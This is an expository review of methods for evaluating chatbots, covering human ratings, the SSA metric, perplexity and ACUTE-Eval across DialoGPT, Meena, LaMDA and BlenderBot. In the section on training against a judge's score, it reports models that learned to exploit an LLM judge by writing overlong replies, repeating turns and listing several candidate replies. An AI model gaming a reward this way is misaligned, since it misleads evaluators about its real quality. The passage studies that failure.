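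Zhang and colleagues write in their appendix that the differences between the plain model and people were not statistically significant. Their table contradicts this on two of the three questions, with p = 0.0001 for humanness and an even smaller value for informativeness. Only the difference in relevance, at p = 0.055, was not significant. Plain DialoGPT was therefore close to the commenters but measurably behind them.

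These p-values are probably too small. They match what 6,000 independent votes would give, but three judges voted on each pair of replies, and people who look at the same pair tend to agree. If the three had always agreed, there would in effect have been only 2,000 votes, and the p-value for the re-ranked model's lead on humanness would rise from 0.009 to about 0.14. The true value is somewhere in between, so the evidence that DialoGPT's replies seemed more human than people's is weaker than it looks.

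### Sensible and specific

Such votes show which of two replies people prefer, but both replies may be poor. Adiwardana and colleagues wanted a score that would put any chatbot, and people, on one scale. Their crowd workers first judged whether each reply made sense in context, with instructions to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to the context. After "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific.

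SSA, short for Sensibleness and Specificity Average, is the mean of the two resulting percentages.

To show why they needed the second question, Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. None of the simple bot's replies was specific, so its SSA was (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39% of the time, so its SSA was higher, at 51%.

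A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific, so each reply gets 0 points if it is nonsense, half a point if it is sensible but vague, and a full point if it is both sensible and specific. Very different chatbots can therefore get the same score. A bot that always gave sensible but vague replies would score 50%, and so would a bot that alternated between sensible, specific replies and nonsense.

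### A fixed test and a live one

For the static evaluation, Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a set of 1,477 contexts called the Mini-Turing Benchmark. They started with 315 single remarks, such as "How are you?", from sources including Vinyals and Le's test questions and transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest. They extended these to make 500 contexts of two turns and 662 of three. Some contexts test consistency. If the chatbot's side has already said that it likes science fiction films, the reply "I don't like movies" contradicts this, so it does not count as sensible. Each chatbot replied once to every context, and five workers labeled each reply.

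In the interactive evaluation, people chatted with a bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns, half of them the bot's. The plan was 100 chats per bot, but DialoGPT got 300 and Cleverbot 195. Unlike judges in a Turing test, people knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot. The human score came from 100 chats among 21 Google volunteers, which crowd workers labeled in the same way.

| | Sensible, live | Specific, live | SSA, live | SSA, fixed contexts |
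|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Meena, final version | – | – | 79% | – |
| Meena, basic version | – | – | 72% | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% | – |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% | 44% |
| DialoGPT, 762M | 57% | 39% | 48% | 51% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% | – |

People scored below 100% on sensibleness because they misunderstand each other and make jokes that fail. Their replies were specific much less often than they were sensible, since someone with nothing to say about a topic will answer vaguely. The final version of Meena used a modified decoding method and added a filter for toxic replies.

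Cleverbot did much better in live chats than on the fixed contexts. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that it could steer a live chat towards topics it handled well. Greetings and goodbyes also make up a good part of a 14-turn chat, and both Cleverbot and Mitsuku answer them reliably.

### Why DialoGPT did well in one test and badly in the other

Adiwardana and colleagues point out that Microsoft's judges looked at single turns, while their own test used longer conversations, which are harder. Their choice of model provides some evidence for this. They first tried the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT and found it noticeably worse over several turns than the 762-million-parameter version, although Microsoft's judges had seen no clear difference between the two. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because DialoGPT scored 51% on contexts of one to three turns, hardly better than its 48%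 in live chats.

The human replies used as the standard probably matter more. Microsoft's judges compared DialoGPT's replies with strangers' Reddit comments, some of which baffled them. In Google's test, the human score came from colleagues chatting politely or from crowd workers asked to write replies. A chatbot that often makes no sense could still match Reddit commenters if many of their comments also puzzle outsiders. Neither team rated Reddit comments for sensibleness, so the size of this effect is unknown. In Microsoft's test, DialoGPT also faced a familiar kind of conversation, because the contexts came from Reddit, the source of its training data.

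The decoders also differed, since the one Google's researchers wrote for DialoGPT sampled replies without ranking them. If ranking helped DialoGPT as much as it helped Meena, its SSA in live chats would rise to about 58%, level with Mitsuku and Cleverbot but still far below Meena.

In live chats, 57% of DialoGPT's replies made sense and 39% were also specific, which means 68% of its sensible replies were specific. The figure was 66% for Cleverbot, 56% for Mitsuku and 77% for people. These scores don't support very well the impression Adiwardana and colleagues also had, from browsing transcripts, that DialoGPT prefers short, generic replies. Its main problem was that 43% of its replies made no sense.

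### How much the scores can be trusted

Workers often disagreed about individual replies. In the static tests of Meena, they agreed on 76% of labels for sensibleness and 66% for specificity. Some of that agreement is luck, and Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply that workers called roughly 71% of replies sensible. Two workers who labeled at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.71 × 0.29 = 41% of the time. The real workers disagreed 24% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.24/0.41, or 0.42. Alpha for specificity was 0.30. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67.

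Adiwardana and colleagues consider the agreement among workers reasonable for subjective questions, and they report only averages over hundreds of replies, in which random disagreements largely cancel out. When they repeated the evaluation of Meena seven times, the standard deviation was 2 points in the static test and 1 in the live one. The 23-point gap between Meena and the best older chatbots is therefore too large to come from random disagreement. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the workers share, such as a preference for longer replies.

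To check that SSA measures something like human-likeness, Adiwardana and colleagues asked workers whether each reply in a static test looked like one a person might give. Across the chatbots and people, SSA accounted for 96% of the variation in these judgements (R² = 0.96). Sensibleness alone accounted for 99% and specificity alone for 89%, so the check gives no support for adding specificity to the metric. It was unlikely to, because a vague reply such as "I don't know" is also something a person might say. The case for specificity is that people find vague replies boring, which these workers were not asked about.

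The comparisons between chatbots are less even than they appear in the table, because different people talked to different bots. Crowd workers talked to Meena, DialoGPT and Cleverbot. Mitsuku and XiaoIce had no free API, so 43 volunteers inside Google talked to Mitsuku on its website and 29 Mandarin-speaking volunteers talked to XiaoIce. The human pairs had an advantage over every bot, because people who know they are talking to a machine sometimes say odd things to test its limits. Mitsuku's makers said the version on their website was not the one that had won the Loebner Prize five times.

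XiaoIce was tested under the worst conditions. Most of the volunteers shared one Weibo account, and there was no clear way to clear its memory between chats, so XiaoIce built a single profile from several people. Its developers also said that Weibo was then running a limited version. As a check, four Mandarin-speaking volunteers relabeled 25 of the conversations and got an SSA of 36%, so the crowd workers had not been unusually harsh.

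XiaoIce's SSA of 31% is lower than the 35% that a bot with only two replies, "I don't know" and "ok", got on the fixed contexts. But XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, which the two-reply bot would be unlikely to match. Volunteers told Adiwardana and colleagues that XiaoIce showed empathy and personality, though its replies were often generic or beside the point. SSA does not measure empathy or how well a bot keeps users coming back, which was XiaoIce's purpose. Adiwardana and colleagues list empathy, humor, deep reasoning and knowledge among the qualities that a fuller measure might include.

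Outsiders may not judge a conversation as the person who had it would. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) tested this on 100 conversations between Alexa users and the researchers' own Alexa Prize chatbot. One of the researchers, who had more than three years' experience with such systems, rated each conversation from 1 to 5, as the users had done. Agreement between the researcher and the users, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.13. It rose only to 0.22 when Finch and Choi reduced the ratings to low and high. The researcher was much stricter, giving the top rating to 3 conversations, while users gave it to 20. Finch and Choi call the result preliminary because it rests on one person's judgement and because users' ratings in the Alexa Prize were very erratic. The result matters for SSA because outsiders labeled all the chats with Mitsuku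 and XiaoIce and all those between people.

### LaMDA and the growing list of questions

Raters scored Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, on the same 1,477 contexts. The scores of its largest fine-tuned version work out to an SSA of about 86%, above the 82% that people scored on these contexts in the Meena study. Thoppilan and colleagues argue that a reply can be sensible and specific and still be poor. For example, a chatbot asked how to throw a ball might unhelpfully answer that you pick it up and then throw it.

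They therefore added a question about whether the reply was interesting, meaning that it would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or was unexpected, witty or insightful. Raters could answer yes, no or maybe, and a reply passed if at least three of five said yes. They answered this question only for replies they had already marked as sensible and specific, so the share of interesting replies can rise just because more replies pass the earlier questions. This seems to have happened with the largest model. Fine-tuning raised its share of interesting replies by about ten points, but the share of specific replies that were interesting rose only from 32% to 33%.

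The safety ratings used different conversations, in which people deliberately tried to provoke LaMDA. Google wrote rules covering things such as medical advice, slurs and conspiracy theories. Three raters checked each reply against the rules, and it counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation. A reply could therefore pass even if all three raters objected to it, as long as each cited a different rule. Thoppilan and colleagues note that the final score treats mild and severe violations alike and that the rules reflect American society.

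To measure groundedness, three raters decided whether a reply made claims about the outside world and whether a known source supported them. Groundedness is the share of replies making such claims that are supported. A chatbot could raise this score by making only the safest claims, so Thoppilan and colleagues also report informativeness, the share of all replies that make supported claims. If 40 of 100 replies make claims and sources support 30 of those replies, groundedness is 75% and informativeness is 30%.

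LaMDA's replies were rated interesting more often than crowd workers' replies to the same contexts. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that this may be a weak baseline, because the workers had little training and no incentive to write well. DialoGPT's win over Reddit commenters had the same weakness, since both results depended on which people wrote the human replies.

Research teams outside Google rarely asked raters the same questions. Finch and Choi surveyed 20 papers on open-domain chatbots published from 2018 to 2020 and found that people had rated 21 differently named qualities, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Nine papers included ratings of fluency, on four different scales ranging from 0–2 to 1–10. Some of the qualities differed only in name, and Finch and Choi reduced the list to eight, including relevance and informativeness. They treated sensibleness as a form of relevance and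 specificity as a form of informativeness.

Sixteen of the 20 papers used static evaluation and only two used live chats. The Meena paper was the only one to use both. Static evaluation is cheaper, but Finch and Choi point out that raters cannot tell from a single reply whether a chatbot repeats itself, forgets what the user said earlier or recovers from a misunderstanding. For example, Meena tended to repeat itself late in live chats, which no test of single replies could have shown.

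### Rating single replies in 2026

Researchers still collect ratings of this kind. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers through the freelancing site Upwork to write 800 conversations about everyday matters such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. At each point in a conversation, language models wrote a candidate for the next turn. Five people compared each candidate with the writer's own version for content and style, and marked whether it was a reasonable continuation. Raters in pilot studies had struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so Subasic and colleagues made this a yes-or-no question, much like the sensibleness question used to evaluate Meena.

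Agreement among the raters was no better than in 2020. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. They could still tell good replies from bad in clear cases, giving random replies the lowest marks and paraphrases of the writer's own reply the highest.

Between real models, however, reasonableness scores were nearly flat from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, while ratings of content and style were different for older and newer models. Subasic and colleagues conclude that raters need a reference reply to pick up finer differences. A simpler explanation is that almost every current model produces a reasonable next turn in an everyday conversation. On the same kind of question in 2020, XiaoIce scored 45% and people scored 97%.

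Other researchers have moved to rating whole conversations or have automated the rating. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a competition to build automatic metrics that score entire conversations on up to ten qualities. The organizers ranked the entries by how well their scores matched people's ratings of chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, GPT-4o scored each reply and each whole conversation on four qualities, one of which combined specificity with engagement.

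## Perplexity as a substitute for human ratings

Five crowd workers labeled each of Meena's replies in the static tests, which is too slow and expensive for checking every small change to a model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, needs no raters. Training lowers it directly, and a program can compute it in minutes on conversations held back from training. If it also tracked people's ratings, developers could improve a chatbot by lowering a single number. Adiwardana and colleagues reported that perplexity did track ratings, which was the most striking claim in their work on Meena.

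### The evidence from Meena

The Meena researchers trained versions of the model that differed in the number of layers, the number of attention heads (parallel units that weigh the earlier tokens) and the length of training. Some used the ordinary Transformer and others the Evolved Transformer. Some learned from the token that came next in the text, and others from the probabilities that another model assigned. Crowd workers then rated the versions. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in live chats (R² = 0.93) and 94% on the fixed contexts.

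The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people in live chats. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lower perplexity might be enough to close the gap. They described the relation as close to linear but did not know whether it would continue below 10.2.

There is good reason to expect some connection between perplexity and human ratings, because a model can predict a reply well only by using what came before it. Small differences in perplexity also compound over a reply. The best version, with a perplexity of 10.2, gave a typical ten-token reply about 1.6 times the probability that the best ordinary Transformer gave it with a perplexity of 10.7, since (10.7/10.2)¹⁰ is about 1.6.

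If a model's probabilities exactly matched people's, replies sampled from it would be statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The real replies in Meena's data were social media messages, so such a model would get the SSA of people on social media, which nobody measured, rather than the 86% that Google volunteers got when chatting with one another.

Low perplexity does not guarantee good replies unless the model is perfect. A model that produced nonsense half the time and otherwise replied exactly as people do would give every real reply half the probability that a perfect model would. Over a 20-token reply, that raises perplexity by only 3.5%, for example from 10.2 to 10.6. Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to what people wrote, and it is much less sensitive to what else the model might write.

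The correlation comes from one family of models. All the versions shared a corpus, a vocabulary and a decoding method, and differed mostly in size, design and amount of training. A larger or better-trained network probably improves at both prediction and conversation.

LaMDA is a partial test of whether more pre-training alone would have been enough. Its largest version had about fifty times as many parameters as the basic Meena, but before fine-tuning, its ratings on the same fixed contexts work out to an SSA of 65%, compared with Meena's 72%. However, dialogue made up a smaller share of LaMDA's training data, so it may not have predicted conversations better than Meena did.

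### Scores that cannot be compared

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a program splits the text. Suppose a model gives the word "Barcelona" a probability of 1/100. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 100. If the vocabulary splits it into three pieces, and the model is certain of the last two once it has the first, the perplexity is the cube root of 100, or about 4.6, even though the model has predicted the word equally well.

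Differences in vocabulary affect BlenderBot's published perplexities. On Reddit comments, the 90-million-parameter model scored 25.6 with a vocabulary of 55,000 tokens, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3 with a vocabulary of 8,000. If the smaller vocabulary split the same text into 25% more pieces, a perplexity of 25.6 would become 13.4 with no improvement in prediction. Roller and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' scores for this reason. Meena also had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, but its perplexity of 10.2 is not comparable with BlenderBot's 13.3 because the test conversations were different.

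Some chatbots have no perplexity because they don't assign probabilities to tokens. Mitsuku follows written rules, and Cleverbot looks up old messages. Roller and colleagues also built a retrieval system, which picks its reply from the messages in its training data, and scored it by how often it ranked the real reply first among a set of candidates. Their larger version did so 90% of the time with 20 candidates from ConvAI2 and 70% of the time with 100 from Empathetic Dialogues.

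Perplexity cannot show whether a retrieval system is better than a generative one, and in this case the answer depended on the decoder. In self-chat, judges preferred a retrieval system to the 90-million-parameter generative model by 67% to 33%. When the generative model had to write at least 20 tokens and both systems talked to people, judges preferred the generative model by 71% to 29%.

### BlenderBot's counterexamples

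The 2.7- and 9.4-billion-parameter versions of BlenderBot shared a vocabulary, training data and a decoder, so their perplexities are comparable. The larger model predicted better, but people preferred to talk to the smaller one:

| | 2.7B | 9.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Reddit, before fine-tuning | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Average perplexity on the four small datasets, after fine-tuning | 8.98 | 8.59 |
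| Preferred to Meena for a long chat | 75% | 67% |
| Sounded more human than Meena | 65% | 66% |
| Preferred to people for a long chat | 49% | 45% |
| Preferred to each other for a long chat | 56% | 44% |

Roller and colleagues conclude that the relation between perplexity and people's judgments is not straightforward, but the evidence from this pair is weaker than it looks. They give neither the number of votes nor a significance test for the direct comparison. With about 140 votes, as in their self-chat tests, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in six. The three comparisons on engagingness (which speaker people would rather talk to) agree, but they probably reused the same 100 conversations per model, so an unrepresentative batch could have affected all three.

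It also matters what raters were asked. Adiwardana and colleagues offered SSA as a stand-in for human-likeness, and the two models tied when raters judged which speaker sounded more human. This pair is therefore stronger evidence against perplexity as a guide to engagingness than against the original claim.

A second counterexample is much clearer. Setting a minimum reply length turned the 2.7-billion-parameter model's tie with Meena on engagingness into a win with 75% of the votes, and raised its share of the votes for sounding more human from 46% to 65%. The network did not change, so its perplexity stayed the same.

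Roller and colleagues also tested a method called retrieve and refine, in which a retrieval system picks a message written by a person and adds it to the context before the generative model writes its reply. This raised the average perplexity of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 8.98 to 9.78. Yet with plain beam search, people preferred the 90-million-parameter model with retrieval to the same model without it. The advantage disappeared when replies had a minimum length. The retrieved messages had probably helped by making dull replies livelier, and the minimum length had a similar effect.

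Adiwardana and colleagues made their claim only for a fixed decoding strategy, their original sample-and-rank settings, so the examples about decoding fall outside it. But this restriction makes the claim less useful. Their own changes to Meena's decoding raised its SSA in live chats from 72% to 79%, half the distance to people's 86%, while its perplexity stayed at 10.2.

### Training on real replies or on a judge's score

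*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested this idea by changing a model's training objective and then measuring both prediction and human preference. The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant, and 11,118 conversations from DailyDialog, in which the model had to produce the next turn.

One kind of training raised the probability of the turn the person wrote, which was also Meena's objective. The other used reinforcement learning to make replies more likely if they scored highly with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score replies. The judge gave each reply up to one point for having the same meaning as the real turn and up to one for including all its information.

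Each kind came in two versions, one that replied directly and one that first wrote out some reasoning. Reasoning complicates the first kind, because the probability of a reply becomes an average over every line of reasoning the model might write, which is far too many to compute. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used a lower bound:

ln p(reply | context) ≥ average over reasoning of ln p(reply | context, reasoning)

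Suppose there are two equally likely lines of reasoning, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. Its overall probability is 0.25, which has a logarithm of −1.39. The average of the two separate logarithms is lower, at −1.61, as the formula requires. Training raises this average, partly by favoring reasoning that makes the real reply more probable.

Two people then compared the model's reply with the real one in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. If the model's replies were as good as the real ones, they would be chosen about 50% of the time.

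| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Real replies, direct | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score, direct | −4.4 | None |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | None |

If these are natural logarithms per token, the perplexities run from 3.5 for the best model to about 27,000 for the worst. The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for the version with reasoning, yet its replies never won a comparison. The models had learned to exploit the judge. They wrote very long replies, repeated recent turns word for word, needlessly reaffirmed details, and listed several possible replies in parentheses. Listing alternatives makes sense when the score depends on matching a particular reply that the model cannot see.

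Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters. They also tried rewarding suitable length, but that led to new tricks.

The ranking by log-probability matches the ranking by votes, as it did for Meena, and here too the models shared a corpus and a vocabulary. But the test was small, and the two versions trained on real replies differ by only five judgments out of 200, which is no evidence that reasoning made the replies better. The judge was also weak, since it was the same 3-billion-parameter model that was being trained. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool, but Gandhi and colleagues did not train with it because of the cost. In this experiment the judge was a poor substitute for real replies, though a stronger one might do better.

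### Perplexity in tuned assistants

Gandhi and colleagues wanted a model that talks like a person. For assistants, whose users mostly want good answers, the relation between perplexity and human ratings often breaks down. In an early case, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples of good answers. The model's answers kept improving while its perplexity on held-out examples got worse, so they decided when to stop training by reading its answers to 50 test questions. With so few examples, the model probably became too confident in its own phrasing, which lowers the probability it gives to other people's good answers without making its own answers worse.

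Better prediction before fine-tuning does not guarantee a better assistant afterwards either. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pre-training. The untuned model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answers, than the 2.3-trillion-token copy. They did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family at these amounts of training.

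Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared models before and after post-training on 1,024 Reddit threads. They measured the perplexity of the comment a person had actually written and of a reply the model itself had generated:

| Model | Person's reply, before tuning | Person's reply, after | Own reply, before | Own reply, after |
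|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

After tuning, every model predicted people's comments less well and its own replies much better. Qwen3-14B normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, which may explain some of its jump to 86. Developers use post-training to improve answers, so a measure that gets worse with it cannot rank assistants by answer quality.

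Low perplexity does not show that a model's generated text is good. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a second language model to score generated passages, and a passage made up of repetitions received one of the lowest perplexities. Meena's loop about wanting to go to Japan would presumably also have received a low perplexity.

Kang and colleagues also explain why raters and perplexity can disagree even about human-likeness. In a 2025 Turing test, judges compared a GPT model with a real person and picked the model as the human 70% of the time. They note that judges who could not tell the two apart would have picked it half the time. A program can do better than that by always giving the reply that seems most human, while real people vary and sometimes seem odd. A judge who reads one conversation cannot detect this lack of variety, but it raises the program's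 perplexity on human text, because the program gives very little probability to the odder things people write.

Variety matters when a model simulates a population of users, which is now an important use for training on real replies. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the user's side of conversations with ChatGPT. Its perplexity on new users' messages was 4.3, compared with 21.4 for a Llama assistant of the same size told to act as a user. A detector of AI-written text scored its messages 80 out of 100 on average for seeming human, compared with 90 for real users and 0.2 for the Llama assistant.

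Their other results show that perplexity is still an unreliable guide to how a model writes. A 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant predicted real messages better than USP-8b, a model fine-tuned to imitate users (perplexity 16.1 against 21.8), but it still wrote like an assistant. Its messages scored 0.1 for seeming human, while USP-8b's scored 78.

Naous and colleagues also found that an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted users' messages worse than its tuned version, with a perplexity of 48 against 21. Kang and colleagues found the opposite on Reddit. The format of the conversation may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues gave their untuned models plain transcripts, whereas the special markers of a chat format are rare in an untuned model's training data. If so, perplexity depends on how researchers format the conversation, as well as on the text and the vocabulary.

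Simulated users trained on real users' messages make tests harder. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of math and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the model trained on real users did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a similar gap in training: assistants trained with role-playing language models did much worse with a simulator trained on real users' messages, while an assistant trained with that simulator also handled the role-players. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), such simulators often copy human behavior better than prompted models do, but are harder to adapt to new kinds of users or new assistants.

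## Human comparison of whole conversations

BlenderBot beat Meena and nearly tied with people in evaluations where judges read whole conversations and picked the speaker they preferred. Facebook researchers had developed this method a year earlier because they distrusted the two usual ones, in which judges compare single replies or score a finished chat from 1 to 5.

### What single replies and scores miss

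*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) argues, as Finch and Choi do, that tests of single replies cannot reveal a bot that repeats itself. If a bot asks "Do you have any hobbies?" in every reply, the question looks friendly in each test item because people wrote the turns before it. A real user would be tired of it by the third reply. For the same reason, these tests miss contradictions between a bot's own replies.

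A score for the whole chat can reflect these faults, but judges use the scale differently. Suppose a lenient judge gives good chats a 5 and poor ones a 4, while a strict judge gives them a 3 and a 2. If the lenient judge talks to the worse bot and the strict judge to the better one, the worse bot gets a 4 and the better one a 3. With many judges these differences mostly cancel out, but they add noise that makes it harder to detect real differences between bots.

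Li and colleagues add that the first bot a judge evaluates affects that judge's later scores, so scores from different studies are not comparable and researchers have to test old bots again alongside new ones. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that scores also depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different crowd workers were online.

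### Two chats and one choice

In ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues proposed, judges choose between two bots instead of scoring them. The researchers first collect conversations between people and each bot. A judge then sees two of these side by side, one with each bot. The bots' turns are in color and the people's are in gray, so that the judge concentrates on the bots. The judge answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and must pick one of the two. A binomial test then gives the probability that coin flips would produce a result at least as lopsided.

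The first pair each judge sees is a check, with one conversation between two people and another between a person and a weak bot. The researchers discard the votes of anyone who does not prefer the human speaker to the bot. They also discard judges who never give a reason for their choices, and they limit how many votes each judge can cast. When they compared a bot with itself, the votes split nearly 50–50, as they should.

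Li and colleagues chose the wording of the questions by testing 13 versions on about 20 judges each and keeping the ones on which judges agreed most. For example, 69.6% agreed when asked "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", but 86.7% agreed on a version that had them call one speaker interesting and the other boring. This evidence is thin because each version had so few judges and all of them saw the same hand-picked pair of conversations. Each figure has a margin of error of 15 to 20 points, so even this gap could be chance. The main benefit of the tuning was probably that later studies used the same questions.

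Judges need only transcripts, so researchers can reuse old conversations. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots, mostly using transcripts from earlier studies that had never tested those bots against each other. The ranking of the bots was consistent, with no case of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. People ranked first, but judges preferred them to the best bot, a retrieval system, by only 53% to 47%.

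Self-chat removes the need to find people to talk to the bots. It ranked six of the seven bots in the same order as conversations with people did. The exception, Hugging Face's bot, ranked fourth when it talked to people and last when it talked to itself, because those conversations with itself quickly broke down. Li and colleagues therefore recommend self-chat for early experiments but advise caution with its results.

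The ACUTE-Eval paper also argues that its method detects differences that scores miss, but the evidence is mixed. Earlier studies had scored nine of the pairs for engagingness and found five statistically significant differences. ACUTE-Eval found all nine significant with self-chats but only three with human conversations. A bot's faults are probably easier to spot in self-chats, where both speakers share them. On a second set of bots, which talked about Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-Eval with human conversations found eight significant differences and scores found six.

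Reading a conversation can also leave a different impression from taking part in it. In the Wikipedia tests, participants scored human partners 1.2 points higher than one of the retrieval bots, but judges who read the transcripts preferred the bot by 52% to 48%.

### BlenderBot against Meena

Roller and colleagues used ACUTE-Eval to compare BlenderBot with Meena, for which they needed only the Meena transcripts Google had published. They collected 100 conversations between crowd workers and each version of BlenderBot, in the same open format as Google's live chats. Judges preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter version to Meena by 75% to 25% as a partner for a long conversation, and by 65% to 35% when choosing which speaker sounded more human.

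The version with Reddit pre-training alone, which was closest to Meena in size and training, won by only 53% to 47% and 56% to 44%, and neither result was significant. BlenderBot's large margin therefore depended on its fine-tuning as well as its minimum reply length. Meena's replies averaged 10.4 tokens, about half the length of BlenderBot's, and people's messages to Meena were also about half as long as their messages to BlenderBot.

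In *LEGOEval*, Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021) repeated the vote to test their software for running such studies. With 114 judgments, BlenderBot won 72% to 28% on engagingness and 68% to 32% on humanness, well within sampling error of the original result. They don't say which conversations the judges read. If they reused the published transcripts, they confirmed that judges vote consistently, but any flaw in the transcripts would have affected both studies.

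There are two reasons to suspect such a flaw. First, Google removed some conversations with toxic content before publishing. Nobody outside Google can tell how this affected the vote, though removing Meena's worst responses probably helped it.

Sources disagree about who talked to Meena. Roller and colleagues say the testers were Google employees who knew which bot it was, because the transcripts contain greetings such as "Hi Meena!" Adiwardana and colleagues say they were crowd workers. Crowd workers might also have known the name, so the greetings do not show which account is right. People who know they are testing a particular bot may probe it with strange questions, which would make its replies look worse next to a relaxed chat with BlenderBot.

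### Which people is the bot as good as?

Roller and colleagues also had judges compare BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between two people. Some of the human conversations were between Google volunteers in Meena's study, and the others were between crowd workers in one of BlenderBot's fine-tuning datasets.

| Comparison on engagingness | Result |
|---|---|
| Meena against Google employees | 28% to 72% |
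| BlenderBot against Google employees | 49% to 51% |
| BlenderBot against crowd workers | 56% to 44% |
| Google employees against crowd workers | 56% to 44% |

BlenderBot did slightly worse than the employees and somewhat better than the crowd workers. Roller and colleagues think the employees' chats were livelier because the employees worked for the same company and may have known each other, while the crowd workers were strangers. They prefer crowd workers as the standard because other researchers can hire them too.

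Neither result shows that BlenderBot was better or worse than people, because the samples were small. If a share p of n independent votes goes to one side, the standard error of that share is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

For an even split among 140 votes, about the number in each of the self-chat tests, the standard error is √(0.25/140), or 4.2 points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. BlenderBot's 75% share against Meena is much further than that from an even split. If the comparisons with people had a similar number of votes, BlenderBot's true share against the employees could have been from 41% to 57%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 votes.

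Roller and colleagues thought the 49% result overstated how close they were to solving conversation, because short, shallow chats hid many of BlenderBot's faults.

### Comparing the methods with each other

Smith and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, tested five ways of collecting human judgments on the same bots. They compared the full 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three weaker relatives. Crowd workers chatted with a bot for six turns each and then either chose between two candidate replies at every turn, marked each reply of a single bot, or gave the bot a final score from 1 to 5. Other workers compared two finished conversations, as in ACUTE-Eval, using either human chats or self-chats. The table gives the full BlenderBot's win rate when workers judged which bot they preferred:

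| Weaker relative | Choice at every turn | Two human chats | Two self-chats | Replies marked singly | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bot, no minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Reddit pre-training only | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

For the last two columns, Smith and colleagues drew ratings of the two bots at random and counted how often the full BlenderBot's rating was higher. For the two columns on individual turns, they ignored the opening turns and counted each conversation as a win for the bot that did better in it, which widens the gaps. Judges chose the full BlenderBot over the Reddit-only version in 80% of turns, and by this method it won 93% of conversations.

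No method was best for all three comparisons. Choosing at every turn worked best for the comparison with the Reddit-only bot, probably because its nonsensical replies are obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation. Differences in reply length stood out when judges saw two bots side by side. The smaller bot was hard to tell from the larger one by any method. On the first turn, though, the smaller bot clearly beat the larger one, perhaps because it was more likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello".

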